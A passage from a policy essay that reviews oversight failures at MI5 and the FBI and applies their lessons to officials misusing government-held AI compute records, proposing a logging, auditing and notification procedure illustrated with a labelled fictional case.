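Deputy Commissioner John Goldring began investigating in September 2025 at the Prime Minister's direction. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026) summarises his findings. The officer who spoke to the BBC knew throughout what had happened and did not report it. Others in MI5 also knew but let the false account stand. X's file contained evidence that should have prompted questions. MI5 twice gave IPCO wrong assurances, relying on answers it had already given in court. Its lawyers had assumed that everyone who contributed to the witness statements understood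 the duty of candour, and had not explained it to them. *MI5, Agent X and False Evidence to the Courts* (2026), a summary by the law firm Irwin Mitchell, adds that Goldring found one senior officer had repeatedly told "lies".

The Home Secretary promised tighter oversight the day the report came out, according to *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts* (Lawless, 2026). MI5 had already apologised to Beth and paid her compensation to settle her claim. Its head, Ken McCallum, started a programme of reforms, which IPCO will monitor.

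No court has punished anyone. On 3 November 2026 the High Court decided that contempt proceedings against MI5, its head or any officer would not be in the public interest (Reuters, *UK spy agency MI5 will not face contempt case for misleading evidence*, 2026). The judges left open the possibility of a prosecution if the police find enough evidence of an offence such as perverting the course of justice.

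In *Spies and judges*, Green disputes most of the court's reasons. The judges thought a fine would take money away from fighting terrorism, but Green notes that courts regularly fine water companies that could have spent the money on preventing pollution. The judges also doubted that they were well placed to test the evidence, although this is a court's normal work. Green agrees with them that a court cannot simply adopt another investigator's findings, particularly when the people concerned dispute them. But this is a much better reason for holding a proper trial of the facts than for holding none. Green also doubts that prosecutors will see a public interest where the judges saw none.

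In July 2025 the Tribunal called for unannounced inspections to test whether public bodies are telling the truth, according to the Centre for Women's Justice's *CWJ response to Investigatory Powers Tribunal’s judgment on MI5’s false evidence* (2025). Such inspections may be more useful than a fine. An inspector who arrived without warning and read X's file could have found the evidence that MI5 overlooked.

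### The Carter Page applications

The best-known American case also involved an agency leaving out facts it held. In October 2016 the FISC approved surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's presidential campaign whom the FBI suspected of working with Russian intelligence. The court renewed its approval in January, April and June 2017. Each of these traditional FISA orders required a sworn application, which Page did not know about and could not correct.

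On 9 December 2019 the Justice Department's Inspector General, Michael Horowitz, reported 17 significant errors and omissions in the four applications. The FBI had not told the court that Page had for years been an approved contact of another US agency and had told that agency about meetings with Russian intelligence officers. The applications also relied on reports by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer. In January 2017 Steele's main source gave FBI staff an account that contradicted parts of those reports, but the FBI obtained two more renewals without telling the court. Before the last renewal, an FBI lawyer named Kevin Clinesmith altered an email to say that Page had not been a source for the other agency.

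FBI staff had many of the facts missing from the applications while the surveillance was still running. NSD told the court about some of the omissions in July 2018, but maintained that the applications were still sound. The court received the full account only from Inspector General Horowitz, more than three years after it approved the first application. He found no documentary or testimonial evidence of intentional misconduct by the agents who helped prepare the applications, but he did not get satisfactory explanations for the errors.

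Rosemary Collyer, then the FISC's presiding judge, responded on 17 December with a public order. She called the FBI's conduct "antithetical to the heightened duty of candor" that applies when only one side appears in court, and added that so many unsupported statements cast doubt on the FBI's other applications. She gave the government until 10 January 2020 to explain under oath how it would make the FBI's applications reliable.

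The Justice Department then conceded that it had lacked probable cause for at least the last two orders, and the FBI agreed to restrict access to what it had collected. The FBI also announced more than 40 changes, including new forms and training, and the court appointed David Kris, a former head of NSD, to assess them. In March 2020 James Boasberg, who had succeeded Collyer, barred staff under disciplinary or criminal review over their FISA work from helping with applications. Clinesmith pleaded guilty to making a false statement, and in January 2021 Boasberg, sitting in the ordinary federal court, sentenced him to 12 months' probation and 400 hours of community service.

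Horowitz also checked whether the Page case was unusual. Since 2001, FBI agents have had to keep a "Woods file" for each application, with a document to support every factual claim. The auditors chose 29 applications from eight field offices. The FBI could not find the files for four, and the auditors found apparent errors or unsupported facts in all the other 25.

Those findings turned out to be less serious than they sounded. After checking, the government told the court that the 29 applications contained 209 errors, of which it considered four material. Many of the rest were slips such as a wrong date. But the final audit, in September 2021, found a broader weakness in record-keeping. Of more than 7,000 applications approved between January 2015 and March 2020, at least 179, or about one in 40, had a missing or incomplete file.

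However, the audit was not a good test for the worst fault in the Page applications, which was omission. A Woods file can show that a document supports a statement, but not that the agent left out another document that casts doubt on it. To find an omission, a reviewer has to read the investigation's own files and look for facts that weaken the application.

### What do reported violations prove?

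American officials often treat a published violation as evidence that oversight works, since it usually became public because government lawyers found it and told the court. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center draws the opposite conclusion because, in her view, the FISC has spent years finding violations, accepting promises of reform and approving the surveillance again, only to learn of more violations.

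Liberty and Privacy International made the same argument to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal in the MI5 data case. They said that a system in which the overseer learns of problems only when the agency reports them cannot be effective, and that four years of silence proved it. The Tribunal blamed MI5 rather than the design of the law, and held that Fulford's robust action in 2019 showed that the safeguards were effective.

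Fulford's response is strong evidence that the Commissioner can act once he knows about a problem, but it is no evidence that he will find out about one. An earlier overseer, the Interception Commissioner, inspected MI5 on 26 November 2014, eight days after the internal minute about unneeded data. The inspection included a briefing on how MI5 deleted material, and he concluded that MI5 had a good level of compliance. The Tribunal found that MI5 had answered his enquiries properly as far as it then understood the problem. If so, MI5 was honest with the Interception Commissioner, and both still missed a serious failure in the area they were discussing.

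A problem may also go unfixed after it is found. In its report for 2025, IPCO disclosed that GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, could not account for thousands of memory sticks, discs and other storage devices, some of which may hold intercepted data. Martin (2026) reports in *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices* that the underlying issues had come up several years earlier, and that the Commissioner was disappointed by how long GCHQ had taken to investigate.

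Goitein's argument is strongest where the same kind of violation continued after the court had imposed a remedy, as with the NSA's searches of upstream data. Repeated approval by itself is weaker evidence, because a judge who believes a fix will work has good reason to approve a programme. The rate of improper FBI queries did eventually fall, though only several years after NSD's first reports.

A case counts in favour of self-reporting if the agency discovered the error through its own checks and reported it promptly. MI5 found its data failures through its own checks but reported them late. The false evidence about Agent X and the omissions about Page meet neither condition, since a journalist exposed the first and an Inspector General the second. These cases are famous because they went badly, so we can't use them to estimate how often self-reporting fails. They do show that it can fail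 for years in agencies with lawyers, compliance staff and a legal duty to report.

### Why report at all?

MI5's papers from late 2018 are unusually frank about the risks the agency saw in reporting and in staying silent. It could lose warrants if it reported, but if it stayed silent and the Commissioner or the Tribunal found out, the policy director expected public censure and "calls to curb our powers". An agency weighing these risks will be more willing to report if it thinks discovery is likely, which is one reason to hold independent inspections even when they find little.

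Penalties can discourage reporting as well as encourage it. If an analyst loses access to a database for every honest mistake, colleagues learn to keep quiet about theirs. Penalties should therefore be heavier for hiding an error or delaying its report than for making it, and people who report their own mistakes early should be treated leniently. Neither country has applied this consistently. Rule 13 sets no penalty for a late notice, and the FBI's disciplinary rules for improper queries mostly concern the query itself. In the cases above, the most effective pressure was Fulford's threat to withhold warrants. It affected MI5's work immediately, and MI5 could remove it by fixing the problem.

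A threat of that kind puts pressure on the organisation, but it does less to help a junior employee who knows that a senior colleague's account is false, as some people at MI5 did. British law lets such an employee give information to the Commissioner without breaching a duty of confidence, but the general employment law that protects whistleblowers from dismissal and other retaliation does not cover intelligence agency staff. American law bans reprisals against intelligence employees who report wrongdoing through approved channels, but largely leaves the President to enforce the ban. As far as is publicly known, no whistleblower exposed any of the three failures.

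Overseers can also discourage reporting by treating a rise in reports as a sign of worse compliance. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 errors in a year and finds 20 percent of them, so it reports 200. The next year it makes 800 and finds half, so it reports 400. Reports have doubled although errors have fallen by a fifth. Judged by the number of reports, MI5 would have looked better before 2019, when it reported nothing about its failing systems, than from 2020, when it began sending IPCO regular error reports.

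An overseer can roughly estimate the true number of errors by having auditors search the same records independently. If staff report 60 errors and the auditors find 50, including 20 that staff also reported, then staff caught 40 percent of the errors the auditors found. If they caught the same share of all errors, the total is about 150. This estimate will usually be too low, because errors that are hard for staff to notice are often hard for auditors to notice too. It also leaves out errors that left no record.

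## What the law now requires if officials misuse compute records

MI5 and the FBI had a legal duty to report their errors to an outside overseer, though they sometimes reported late. Officials who hold compute records generally have no such duty. If one of them looks up a company's training run without a work reason and tells a friend at a rival firm, the disclosure is probably a crime, but no American or EU law clearly requires anyone to tell the company about it.

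### Which records governments hold

| Compute record | Main holder | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Licence files and shipment filings for exported AI chips | US Commerce Department | In force |
| Licence files under the worldwide AI Diffusion rule | US Commerce Department | Issued January 2025, unenforced since May 2025 |
| Licence files under a draft replacement for that rule | US Commerce Department | Withdrawn March 2026 |
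| Identity checks on foreign cloud customers | Cloud companies | Proposed January 2024, no known final rule |
| Quarterly reports on large training runs and clusters | US Commerce Department | Proposed September 2024, no known final rule |
| Notices and technical files under the EU AI Act | European Commission | In force since August 2025 |
| Safety filings under California law | California | In force since January 2026 |
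| Safety filings under New York and Illinois law | The two states | Start in January 2027 |
| Locations of exported chips | US Commerce Department | Proposed in Congress in 2025 |

The licence file is probably the most revealing record the US government already holds. Companies need a licence to send advanced AI chips to certain countries, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles the applications. A licence lists the buyer, recipients, destination, quantity and unit price, according to a 1980s appeal court opinion published on the legal website Justia, and the application contains more information.

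Two attempts to extend licensing to most of the world have stalled. BTW Media's *US withdraws proposed rule on AI chip export controls* reports that the Commerce Department told its enforcement staff on 13 May 2025 to ignore the AI Diffusion rule's new requirements, two days before the main ones were due to start. PYMNTS reported that the draft replacement would have made approval depend partly on how much computing power the end user wanted. BIS would therefore have learned a good deal about customers' plans. The department withdrew the draft on 13 March 2026. A former official told Reuters reporter Freifeld (2026) that the withdrawal probably reflected disagreements within the administration. Existing licences and their files were unaffected.

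BIS has also tried to collect reports on training itself. In *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), it proposed quarterly reports from AI developers and owners of large computing clusters. Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024) gives the thresholds as 10²⁶ operations for a model and 10²⁰ operations a second for a cluster, and says the reports would have had to cover companies' plans for the next six months. Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* explains that the proposal rested mainly on Executive Order 14110 and the Defense Production Act. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A separate proposal from January 2024 would have made American cloud companies verify their foreign customers'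 identities and report some foreign training runs.

The EU AI Act covers smaller runs. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks once it has used, or knows it will use, more than 10²⁵ operations to train a general-purpose model for the EU market. The Commission can also ask for a technical file that gives the computing power and the training time. If a customer rents 8,000 chips for eleven weeks, each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the job uses 40 percent of that capacity, the run takes about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The customer would have to notify the Commission, possibly before the run finished, but the run would fall well below the American proposal's threshold.

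State filings reveal less, because California's law and the similar laws in New York and Illinois (dates from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, 2026) mainly require safety frameworks and incident reports. But California's law applies only to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a new company's first filing could interest a rival by showing that the company is working at that scale.

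Chip-location data could become the most sensitive of these records. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location and would let the Commerce Department keep a register of each chip's location and user. Demand for such a register may grow, since lawmakers questioned Nvidia's chief executive in early December about chips allegedly diverted to China. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), which describes those hearings, also reports that a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Private auditors will therefore hold some of this information too.

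### A breach and an improper look-up

Suppose a BIS official who has a valid login and often handles licence files opens an AI company's application out of curiosity. The application concerns 8,000 chips for a data centre in Abu Dhabi, and its stated purpose is a training run that starts in March. The official then tells a friend who works for a competitor about it.

A security breach usually involves someone getting past a control, such as a hacker using a stolen password or an employee opening a restricted folder. Software can often detect this because the system has a record of who may access what. The BIS official, however, was allowed to open the file and lacked only a work reason, which the system may not have required users to enter. The conversation with the friend took place away from any government computer.

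The US Supreme Court decided a similar case in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. The court ruled that he had not broken the main federal law against hacking, because that law covers people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, and he had entered a permitted part for a bad reason. He had still broken his department's rules, and other laws punish bribery. Under the ruling, though, the BIS official's look-up would probably not count as hacking either.

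Rule 13 covers an improper look-up even if the analyst tells nobody, but the laws that protect compute records mostly cover disclosure.

### What each law requires

| Law | Who must hear about it | How soon | Does the company learn of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export-control confidentiality rule | Nobody | No deadline | No duty to tell it |
| Trade Secrets Act | The Attorney General, under a separate law | "Expeditiously" | No duty to tell it |
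| US federal incident reporting | The federal cybersecurity agency, and Congress if the incident is major | Within an hour for the agency, seven days for Congress | No duty to tell it |
| EU AI Act, Article 78 | Nobody | No deadline | No express duty to tell it |
| Data breach rule for EU institutions | The European Data Protection Supervisor, if personal data is at risk | Within 72 hours where feasible | Only individuals at high risk |

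The U.S. Code's *Enforcement* section on export controls requires the Commerce Department to withhold licence information from the public unless the Secretary decides that releasing it is in the national interest. In practice, this protects companies against outsiders. In a 1980s case, Richard Lessner used the Freedom of Information Act to ask which companies held licences to export to the Soviet Union, and the court upheld the department's refusal. The confidentiality rule does not require anyone to report a violation or inform the company.

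The law also doesn't keep the file within BIS. Agencies that enforce export controls must exchange the licensing information they need for that work, and others can receive it case by case. The Department of Justice's *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act* concluded that under the previous law, too, intelligence and law enforcement agencies could receive licence data without a national-interest finding. There is good reason to share this information, since smuggling can concern more than one agency. But an official who looks up a record out of curiosity may work at another agency, and BIS's access log may not show the look-up.

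Shipment filings have a stricter rule. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Confidentiality of Electronic Export Information* requires them "to be used solely for official purposes", so opening one out of curiosity is a violation even if the official tells nobody what it contains. An official who reads a company's licence file and shipment filings out of curiosity could therefore break this rule by reading the filings, but a different rule would determine whether reading the licence file was also a violation.

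Misuse could come to light through Congress, because the chairman or senior minority member of a relevant committee can demand licence information. For certain applications, Congress also receives the applicant's name, the end user, the location and an estimated value, according to the legal text on CustomsMobile. A committee may not normally reveal what a company submitted in confidence. That ban probably wouldn't stop it from telling the company that an official had opened its file, but the committee would first need a reason to ask about the file.

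The export-control section does not require an agency to notify a company even when the agency plans to disclose the company's information. A comparable American law on chemical weapons, in the U.S. Code's *Confidentiality of information*, requires notice when an agency proposes to disclose protected information in the national interest.

The official most clearly broke the **Trade Secrets Act**, which bans federal employees from disclosing confidential information about a company's trade secrets or operations without legal authority. The penalty is a fine, up to a year in prison, or both, and the employee must lose their job. The offence was telling the friend, and the Act would not apply if the official had read the file without telling anyone.

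The Act contains no reporting duty. A separate statute, section 535 of Title 28, requires federal departments to report suspected crimes by their employees to the Attorney General "expeditiously". This is the closest American equivalent to Rule 13 for compute records, but it is weaker because the report goes to another part of the same administration rather than to a judge, and because it doesn't cover improper conduct that isn't a crime. The statute doesn't require the Attorney General to pass the report to the company, which might hear of the leak only when investigators need a witness or prosecutors file charges.

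A company that discovered the misuse could not sue under the Act. The Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979) that only the government can enforce it, although a company can ask a court to review an agency's decision to release its information under general administrative law. Such review is doubtful here because Congress exempted most export-control functions from it. It was also designed for official decisions, so it is of little use when an official discloses information in a secret conversation.

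The Federal Information Security Modernization Act defines an incident to include a violation of an agency's rules on acceptable computer use, so an improper look-up can qualify even without hacking. Federal agencies report incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, whose long-standing guidelines give them one hour to report after their central security team identifies a possible compromise of federal information. If the incident is "major", the agency must also tell Congress within seven days of having a reasonable basis to think so.

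One leaked licence file would probably not count as a major incident. The White House budget office's definition requires likely harm to interests such as national security, the economy or public confidence, or a large-scale compromise of personal information. The central security team also has to identify the event first, and a manager who discovers that a colleague has been reading files out of curiosity may well treat it as a matter for personnel staff.

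The budget office's 2017 memorandum on data breaches, M-17-12, includes rules on notifying victims. It explicitly covers cases in which an authorised user looks at data for an unauthorised purpose, as the BIS official did, but only if the data is personally identifiable information. The file's details about chips and training dates don't qualify because they are about a company. The compliance manager whose name and telephone number appear on the form therefore has a stronger claim to be notified than the company whose plans were leaked.

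### The European rules

The same thing could happen at the European Commission, where an official in the AI Office might read a developer's notice of a run above 10²⁵ operations. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to respect the confidentiality of the information they obtain, including trade secrets. They may request only strictly necessary data, must protect it with adequate cybersecurity measures, and must delete it when they no longer need it.

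These duties would reduce the number of files available to a curious official, and the American export rules have no equivalent. But Article 78 does not specify what should happen after a violation. The EU's Staff Regulations partly fill this gap by forbidding officials to disclose information without authorisation. They also require colleagues who learn of possible serious misconduct to report it without delay to a superior or the EU's anti-fraud office, but that report stays inside the EU institutions.

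The 72-hour rule comes from Regulation 2018/1725, the data protection law for EU institutions. An institution must notify the Supervisor within 72 hours of becoming aware of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. It must tell the people affected only if the risk is high, so a person whose details an official has read might not be told, as under the British harm test. A company does not count as a person under this rule, so a leak of its training plans triggers the rule only if the file also exposes somebody's personal data.

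Another regulation, from 2023, covers cybersecurity incidents involving any kind of data. It requires an EU institution to send CERT-EU, the institutions' cybersecurity service, an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. An incident can count as significant if it seriously damages a company. But it may not be a cybersecurity incident at all if an official reads a file they are permitted to see and then describes it in a private conversation.

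A court might still find that the Commission had a duty to warn the company. In 1985 the European Court of Justice held the Commission liable to Stanley Adams, who had secretly given it documents about his employer, the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche. The Commission had given Roche copies that helped the company identify him, and did not warn him after learning that Roche was considering a prosecution. The Commission had to pay half his losses because he was partly to blame. Adams was an individual who faced arrest, so the comparison with a company's lost business is imperfect. A company would also have to discover the leak before it could rely on the case.

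### Tax files have better protection

American tax law shows that legislators can deal with improper look-ups directly. Since 1997 it has been a crime for a federal employee to inspect a tax return deliberately and without authority, even if the employee tells no one. The tax authority must notify the taxpayer when prosecutors charge somebody with unauthorised inspection or disclosure and, since 2019, when an agency proposes to discipline an employee for it. Corporations are taxpayers too, so an AI company whose return was improperly read would be notified in either case, and it could sue for damages.

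Notice can take years to arrive. Charles Littlejohn, a contractor for the tax authority, took the tax records of thousands of wealthy Americans in 2020, and prosecutors did not charge him until September 2023. If a training plan leaked, a notice three years later would come too late to protect the product, although it could still help the company claim compensation.

Congress already had the tax rules as a model when it wrote the export-control section in 2018. The section refers to those rules to keep tax return information under their protection, but it does not give licence files the same protection.

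### What the 2026 bills would add

Three bills before Congress would give the government much more information about frontier developers. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place. None had passed by 4 December.

The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed published safeguards. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require large developers to report critical safety incidents and to send a new Under Secretary of Commerce a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The Under Secretary would have to limit access to these reports to staff with "a specific need to know".

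That does limit look-ups, and the BIS official would have broken the rule by opening such a report. But the text's reporting and verification sections set no consequence for breaking it, and do not require anyone to record who opens a report or to tell the developer about misuse. The duty also covers only those two kinds of report. The bill requires secure submission and an exemption from freedom of information law for the longer assessments by independent verification organisations, which would examine the largest developers. State attorneys general could opt in to receive both the reports and the assessments, so dozens more offices might hold copies.

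The bill is much stricter with companies than with officials. A developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after learning enough to believe one had occurred, and could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day for a violation. A developer could stop its own compliance auditors from taking notes or removing documents, but could not do the same to a civil servant. The Under Secretary's yearly report to Congress would cover developers' incidents, with no mention of the department's own. The sponsors' outline, the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), does include reports to Congress on the government's use of emergency powers to restrict a model, so the sponsors had considered supervising officials, at least for that purpose.

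In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group ARI complained that the July bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. The general law that protects federal whistleblowers would still cover Commerce Department staff. Roll Call (2026) reported that NetChoice, a technology industry group, worried that the data-sharing requirements in an earlier draft from June "could risk entrepreneurs' trade secrets and private records". NetChoice has an interest in less regulation, but its concern about the records is reasonable because the government would have no duty to admit losing control of them.

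The other two bills would probably produce even more sensitive information. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which would create a new kind of licence file. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the regulator set limits on the "inputs to the development of frontier models". To enforce a limit on computing power, the regulator would need fairly exact figures for its use. The sponsors' announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), promises strong government oversight and due process but does not mention misuse of the data. Representative Don Beyer said at the time that the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text, so they could add a rule against it.

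If evaluators worked inside a company and read training plans on its systems, the company could detect an improper look-up because its access log would show which files they had opened. Once an evaluator copied the figures into a government report, the company could no longer see who looked at them there.

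## A worked reporting procedure for misuse of compute records

A legislature could close most of these gaps with a procedure modelled on the surveillance regimes. In the illustration below, the office, people, dates and time limits are fictional.

A commerce department has a compute office with 200 officials, who together look up company records 5,000 times a month. The records cover 300 companies, so the average company is looked up about 200 times a year. The office holds export licence files and can ask cloud providers how many chips a customer is using. An independent commissioner oversees the office and can read its systems directly, unlike NSD, which depends on logs from the FBI.

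The power to question cloud providers goes beyond current American law. According to Avellar and Grunewald's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), US export rules did not directly regulate cloud access to chips as of July 2026. They suggest that if BIS limits how much compute cloud providers may sell to some customers, the providers should report each customer's total use twice a year to BIS or accredited auditors.

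On Monday 1 March 2027, an official who handles licences for South-East Asia opens a list of planned data centres in the Gulf and narrows it to one AI developer. The official reads that the company will train a model on 8,000 chips in Abu Dhabi for eleven weeks from 5 April, asks its cloud provider for the developer's current usage, and exports a page of the list, covering six companies, to a spreadsheet. On Tuesday the official emails the spreadsheet to a colleague at another agency who is writing a briefing on demand for chips. On Thursday, over dinner, the official tells a friend at a rival developer about the training run.

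### How these records differ from phone records

A detective obtained the call records of the teacher in Leeds by mistake. An overseer can describe her case in public without identifying her, because she is one of tens of millions of phone users. Describing a developer with plans for 8,000 chips in the Gulf, however, would identify the company to most people in the industry.

The secrets also stay sensitive for different lengths of time. A call to a cancer clinic can embarrass someone years later, while a training plan loses most of its commercial value once the model is on sale. A notice that arrives three months late therefore harms a company more than it would harm the teacher, but the office can safely disclose much more to the company after a year or two.

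Companies have further advantages because their cloud provider can keep its own record of the office's requests and they can afford to sue. But several large cloud providers also develop AI, so a provider may learn that officials are interested in a customer that competes with it. And a company that is smuggling chips could use a lawsuit about a misused file to delay the investigation.

### What counts as access

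Access could be defined broadly as any action that shows a company's unpublished information to a person, copies it, or compares it with other data. This would include filters, exports and automated matching. If access meant only searching for a company by name, the procedure would miss everything the official did on 1 March.

The argument for a narrow definition, as for the FBI's participants filter, is that the official could already read the whole list. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, Justice Department lawyers thought "most, but not necessarily all" of the filter's unrecorded searches would have met the query standard, because each one narrowed an earlier search. Staff of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, who traced the filter back to 2014, considered the privacy risk probably minimal, but nobody can check these judgments without records of the searches.

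The FBI has since changed the filter so that it records each use and shows the standard query prompts, and switched it back on in 2025. The compute office could ask less of its staff by having its software record every filter and export automatically, and requiring a written reason only when an official first opens a company's information for a particular case. Automatic recording takes none of the official's time and preserves the evidence if lawyers later change their minds about what counts.

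The definition should also cover reading records without searching them. The Justice Department told the Board's staff of anecdotal evidence that FBI employees were reading through Section 702 data by hand instead of running queries. If only searches required a reason, officials could avoid giving one by scrolling through the files.

Automated matching needs a different rule. If software compares all 300 companies with a list of suspected smugglers every night, counting each comparison would add about 9,000 look-ups a month and make it hard to find the 5,000 done by people. The office should record each run once, with the companies it covered, and count a look-up only when a person sees a match. Someone outside the team should approve the matching criteria before the software runs, because one bad list can affect every company at once, as the FBI's batch jobs showed.

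### A reason and a case number

Before opening a file, the official must enter a case number and write a sentence explaining why they need it. The FBI's experience suggests that officials should give the reason in their own words rather than pick it from a menu, and should give it before the search rather than after. A compute office can go further and have software check whether the company appears in the case and whether the official works on it, because nearly every proper look-up belongs to a licence application, an inspection or an audit.

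The official in the illustration writes "checking regional capacity" and enters the number of a real case about a Malaysian importer. The software detects that the developer has nothing to do with that case. Refusing to open the file would have prevented the leak, but the same rule would stop an inspector who gets an urgent tip about a shipment before anyone has opened a case. A reasonable compromise is to allow the look-up, mark it for review, and require a supervisor's approval only for exports covering more than ten companies, although this would still allow the six-company spreadsheet.

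### A log that nobody can secretly change

An ordinary log is only as reliable as the people who run the computer. If a friendly administrator deleted the entry for 1 March, an auditor might never know it had existed.

A tamper-evident log makes such a deletion visible. For each entry, software calculates a hash, a short string that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. It then calculates a new hash from each pair of hashes and repeats this until one hash represents the whole log. The office sends that final hash to the commissioner every night. If somebody later removes or rewrites an old entry, the log no longer produces the hash that the commissioner already has. With this structure, called a Merkle tree, the office can also prove that a particular entry is among a year's 60,000 look-ups by supplying only 16 other hashes.

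Hicks, Mavroudis and colleagues (2018) designed such a system, partly for British communications data, in *Verifiable Auditing of Access to Confidential Data*. When the police ask a phone company for records, they add an encrypted entry to a shared log. People can find the entries about themselves using identifiers they share with the police and the phone company, but outsiders cannot tell which entries belong to the same person. The public can also check an auditor's published totals without seeing the underlying requests. The researchers built two prototypes, one with a ledger that several organisations maintain together and one with a more centralised log.

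The system depends on the police and the phone company not colluding, since together they could bypass the log. That is a fair assumption for two separate organisations, but a much weaker one for export licences, because the same office holds the files and employs the people who read them. The department could have a separate body run the file store, so that no file opens until that body has recorded the request.

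Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, adapted three more cryptographic tools to secret court orders for electronic data:

- A **commitment** works like a sealed envelope. A judge publishes a string that hides an order, and can later open it to prove that the order has not changed.
- A **zero-knowledge argument** lets the police prove that a request to a company matches a judge's order without revealing either document.
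- **Multiparty computation** lets many courts add up their figures without showing them to one another.

Frankle and colleagues mention a Brooklyn prosecutor who forged judges' signatures to spy on a love interest for about a year. Under their system, a forged order would not match any judge's commitment, so the prosecutor could not have produced a valid proof. Goldwasser and Park had proposed related methods for secret law, including the FISC's, in *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*.

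However, a proof shows only that the look-ups followed the rule it tests. The official entered a genuine case number on 1 March, so a proof that every look-up had an open case would have succeeded. Even a proof that the company appeared in the case would not establish that the official needed the file. Cryptography also cannot force anyone to make an entry. Frankle and colleagues write that the match between a log and real events "cannot be enforced using technological means alone".

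For an office of 200 people with a trusted commissioner, the nightly fingerprint is probably worth having, but zero-knowledge arguments probably aren't, because the commissioner can read the case files. Zero-knowledge arguments make sense if several countries hold compute records and none will let the others see them.

### Checking every look-up

With 5,000 look-ups a month, a full audit is practical if software does the first check. Suppose 90 percent of look-ups match an open case that the official works on. Spending 15 minutes on each of the other 500 takes an auditor 125 hours a month. Checking one in 20 of the matched look-ups takes another 56 hours, so the job needs slightly more than one full-time auditor. Checking all 5,000 by hand would need about nine auditors.

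The auditors should look at the matched group because an official can misuse a file they handle every day. They should also check every export and matching run, as NSD does with batch jobs. NSD and the FBI's auditors have duplicated each other's work on U.S. person queries. To avoid this, the commissioner's staff could review the look-ups while the office's own auditors test the software and look for systems that aren't connected to the log.

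Staff should still report their own mistakes, but the office cannot rely on them to do so. GAO (2026), Congress's audit agency, found that the FBI depends on staff to report their own breaches of its rules on assessments, a type of early investigation. The FBI noted that this probably undercounts the breaches.

On Monday 8 March, an auditor notices the mismatch from the previous week and asks the official about it. The answer is unconvincing. Four days later, the commissioner's staff compare the office's log with the cloud provider's and find that the provider received two requests for the developer's usage. The office's log has the one from 1 March but not an earlier one from 22 February, which the official had sent through a test account. The tamper-evident log could not reveal this, because the request had never been recorded and nobody had altered the log.

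Such comparisons work only for some records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that cloud providers' existing data covers the main indicators a regulator would need, but each provider has data only on its own customers, and none has data on chips that a company runs itself. Licence files have no outside log. For cloud records, the law should require providers to report any official request that looks improper, as British phone companies must when they notice an authority's error.

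### Deadlines that start with suspicion

| Step | Time limit | In the illustration |
|---|---|---|
| First notice to the commissioner | Two working days after anyone in the office suspects misuse | 10 March |
| Notice to the companies | Five working days after the first notice, unless the commissioner allows a delay | 24 March, after a one-week delay |
| Interim notice to the commissioner | Ten working days after the suspicion, then every 30 days | 22 March |
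| Final notice to the commissioner | 90 days after the suspicion | 4 June |

Starting the procedure at suspicion, rather than at confirmation as in Britain, causes some false alarms but prevents a slow inquiry from delaying the first notice. That notice can be short, identifying the records, the official, any known recipients, and who first suspected misuse and when.

Most of the 500 monthly mismatches will be missing or mistyped case numbers. The office can send the commissioner one monthly list of these and save individual notices for suspected misuse. The commissioner still hears about every error, as the FISC does under Rule 13. The commissioner's staff should check some of the list's entries against the log to look for misuse that has been listed as a clerical error.

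The final notice explains the cause, lists everyone who received the information and describes what the office has repaired. It also reports a search for similar cases, which in this incident means checking every test account. The office should keep all notices in a searchable register. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General warned in 2022 that the lack of a register made trends hard to see, and it reports that the FBI's internal auditors began receiving copies of all NSD's notices to the FISC only in June 2025.

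### Getting the information back

On 9 March the office suspends the official's access and copies the relevant logs and emails. It delays deleting the spreadsheet because investigators need it to trace where the information went, as the FBI found with its over-retained data.

The copy at the other agency is fairly easy to recall if the office's software gives each export a serial number. The colleague deletes the spreadsheet, then checks the briefing and finds two of the spreadsheet's figures in it. Those figures carry no serial number, so the recall covers them only because the colleague remembers using them.

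The friend at the rival company cannot forget the conversation. The office could ask the rival's lawyers to keep the friend away from decisions about competing products, but the request would confirm the story and might spread it to people who had not heard it. The developer should have a say in whether the office makes the request, since it would be the one harmed by a mistake. That gives the office a reason to tell the developer early, and this reason has no close parallel in surveillance.

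### Grading the harm

British law makes notification depend on proof of significant harm. That would work badly here because the office has no idea what the rival was planning and so cannot tell how useful the leak was. The procedure instead grades what happened to the information:

- In a **slip**, an official opens the wrong file, notices, and closes it without copying anything.
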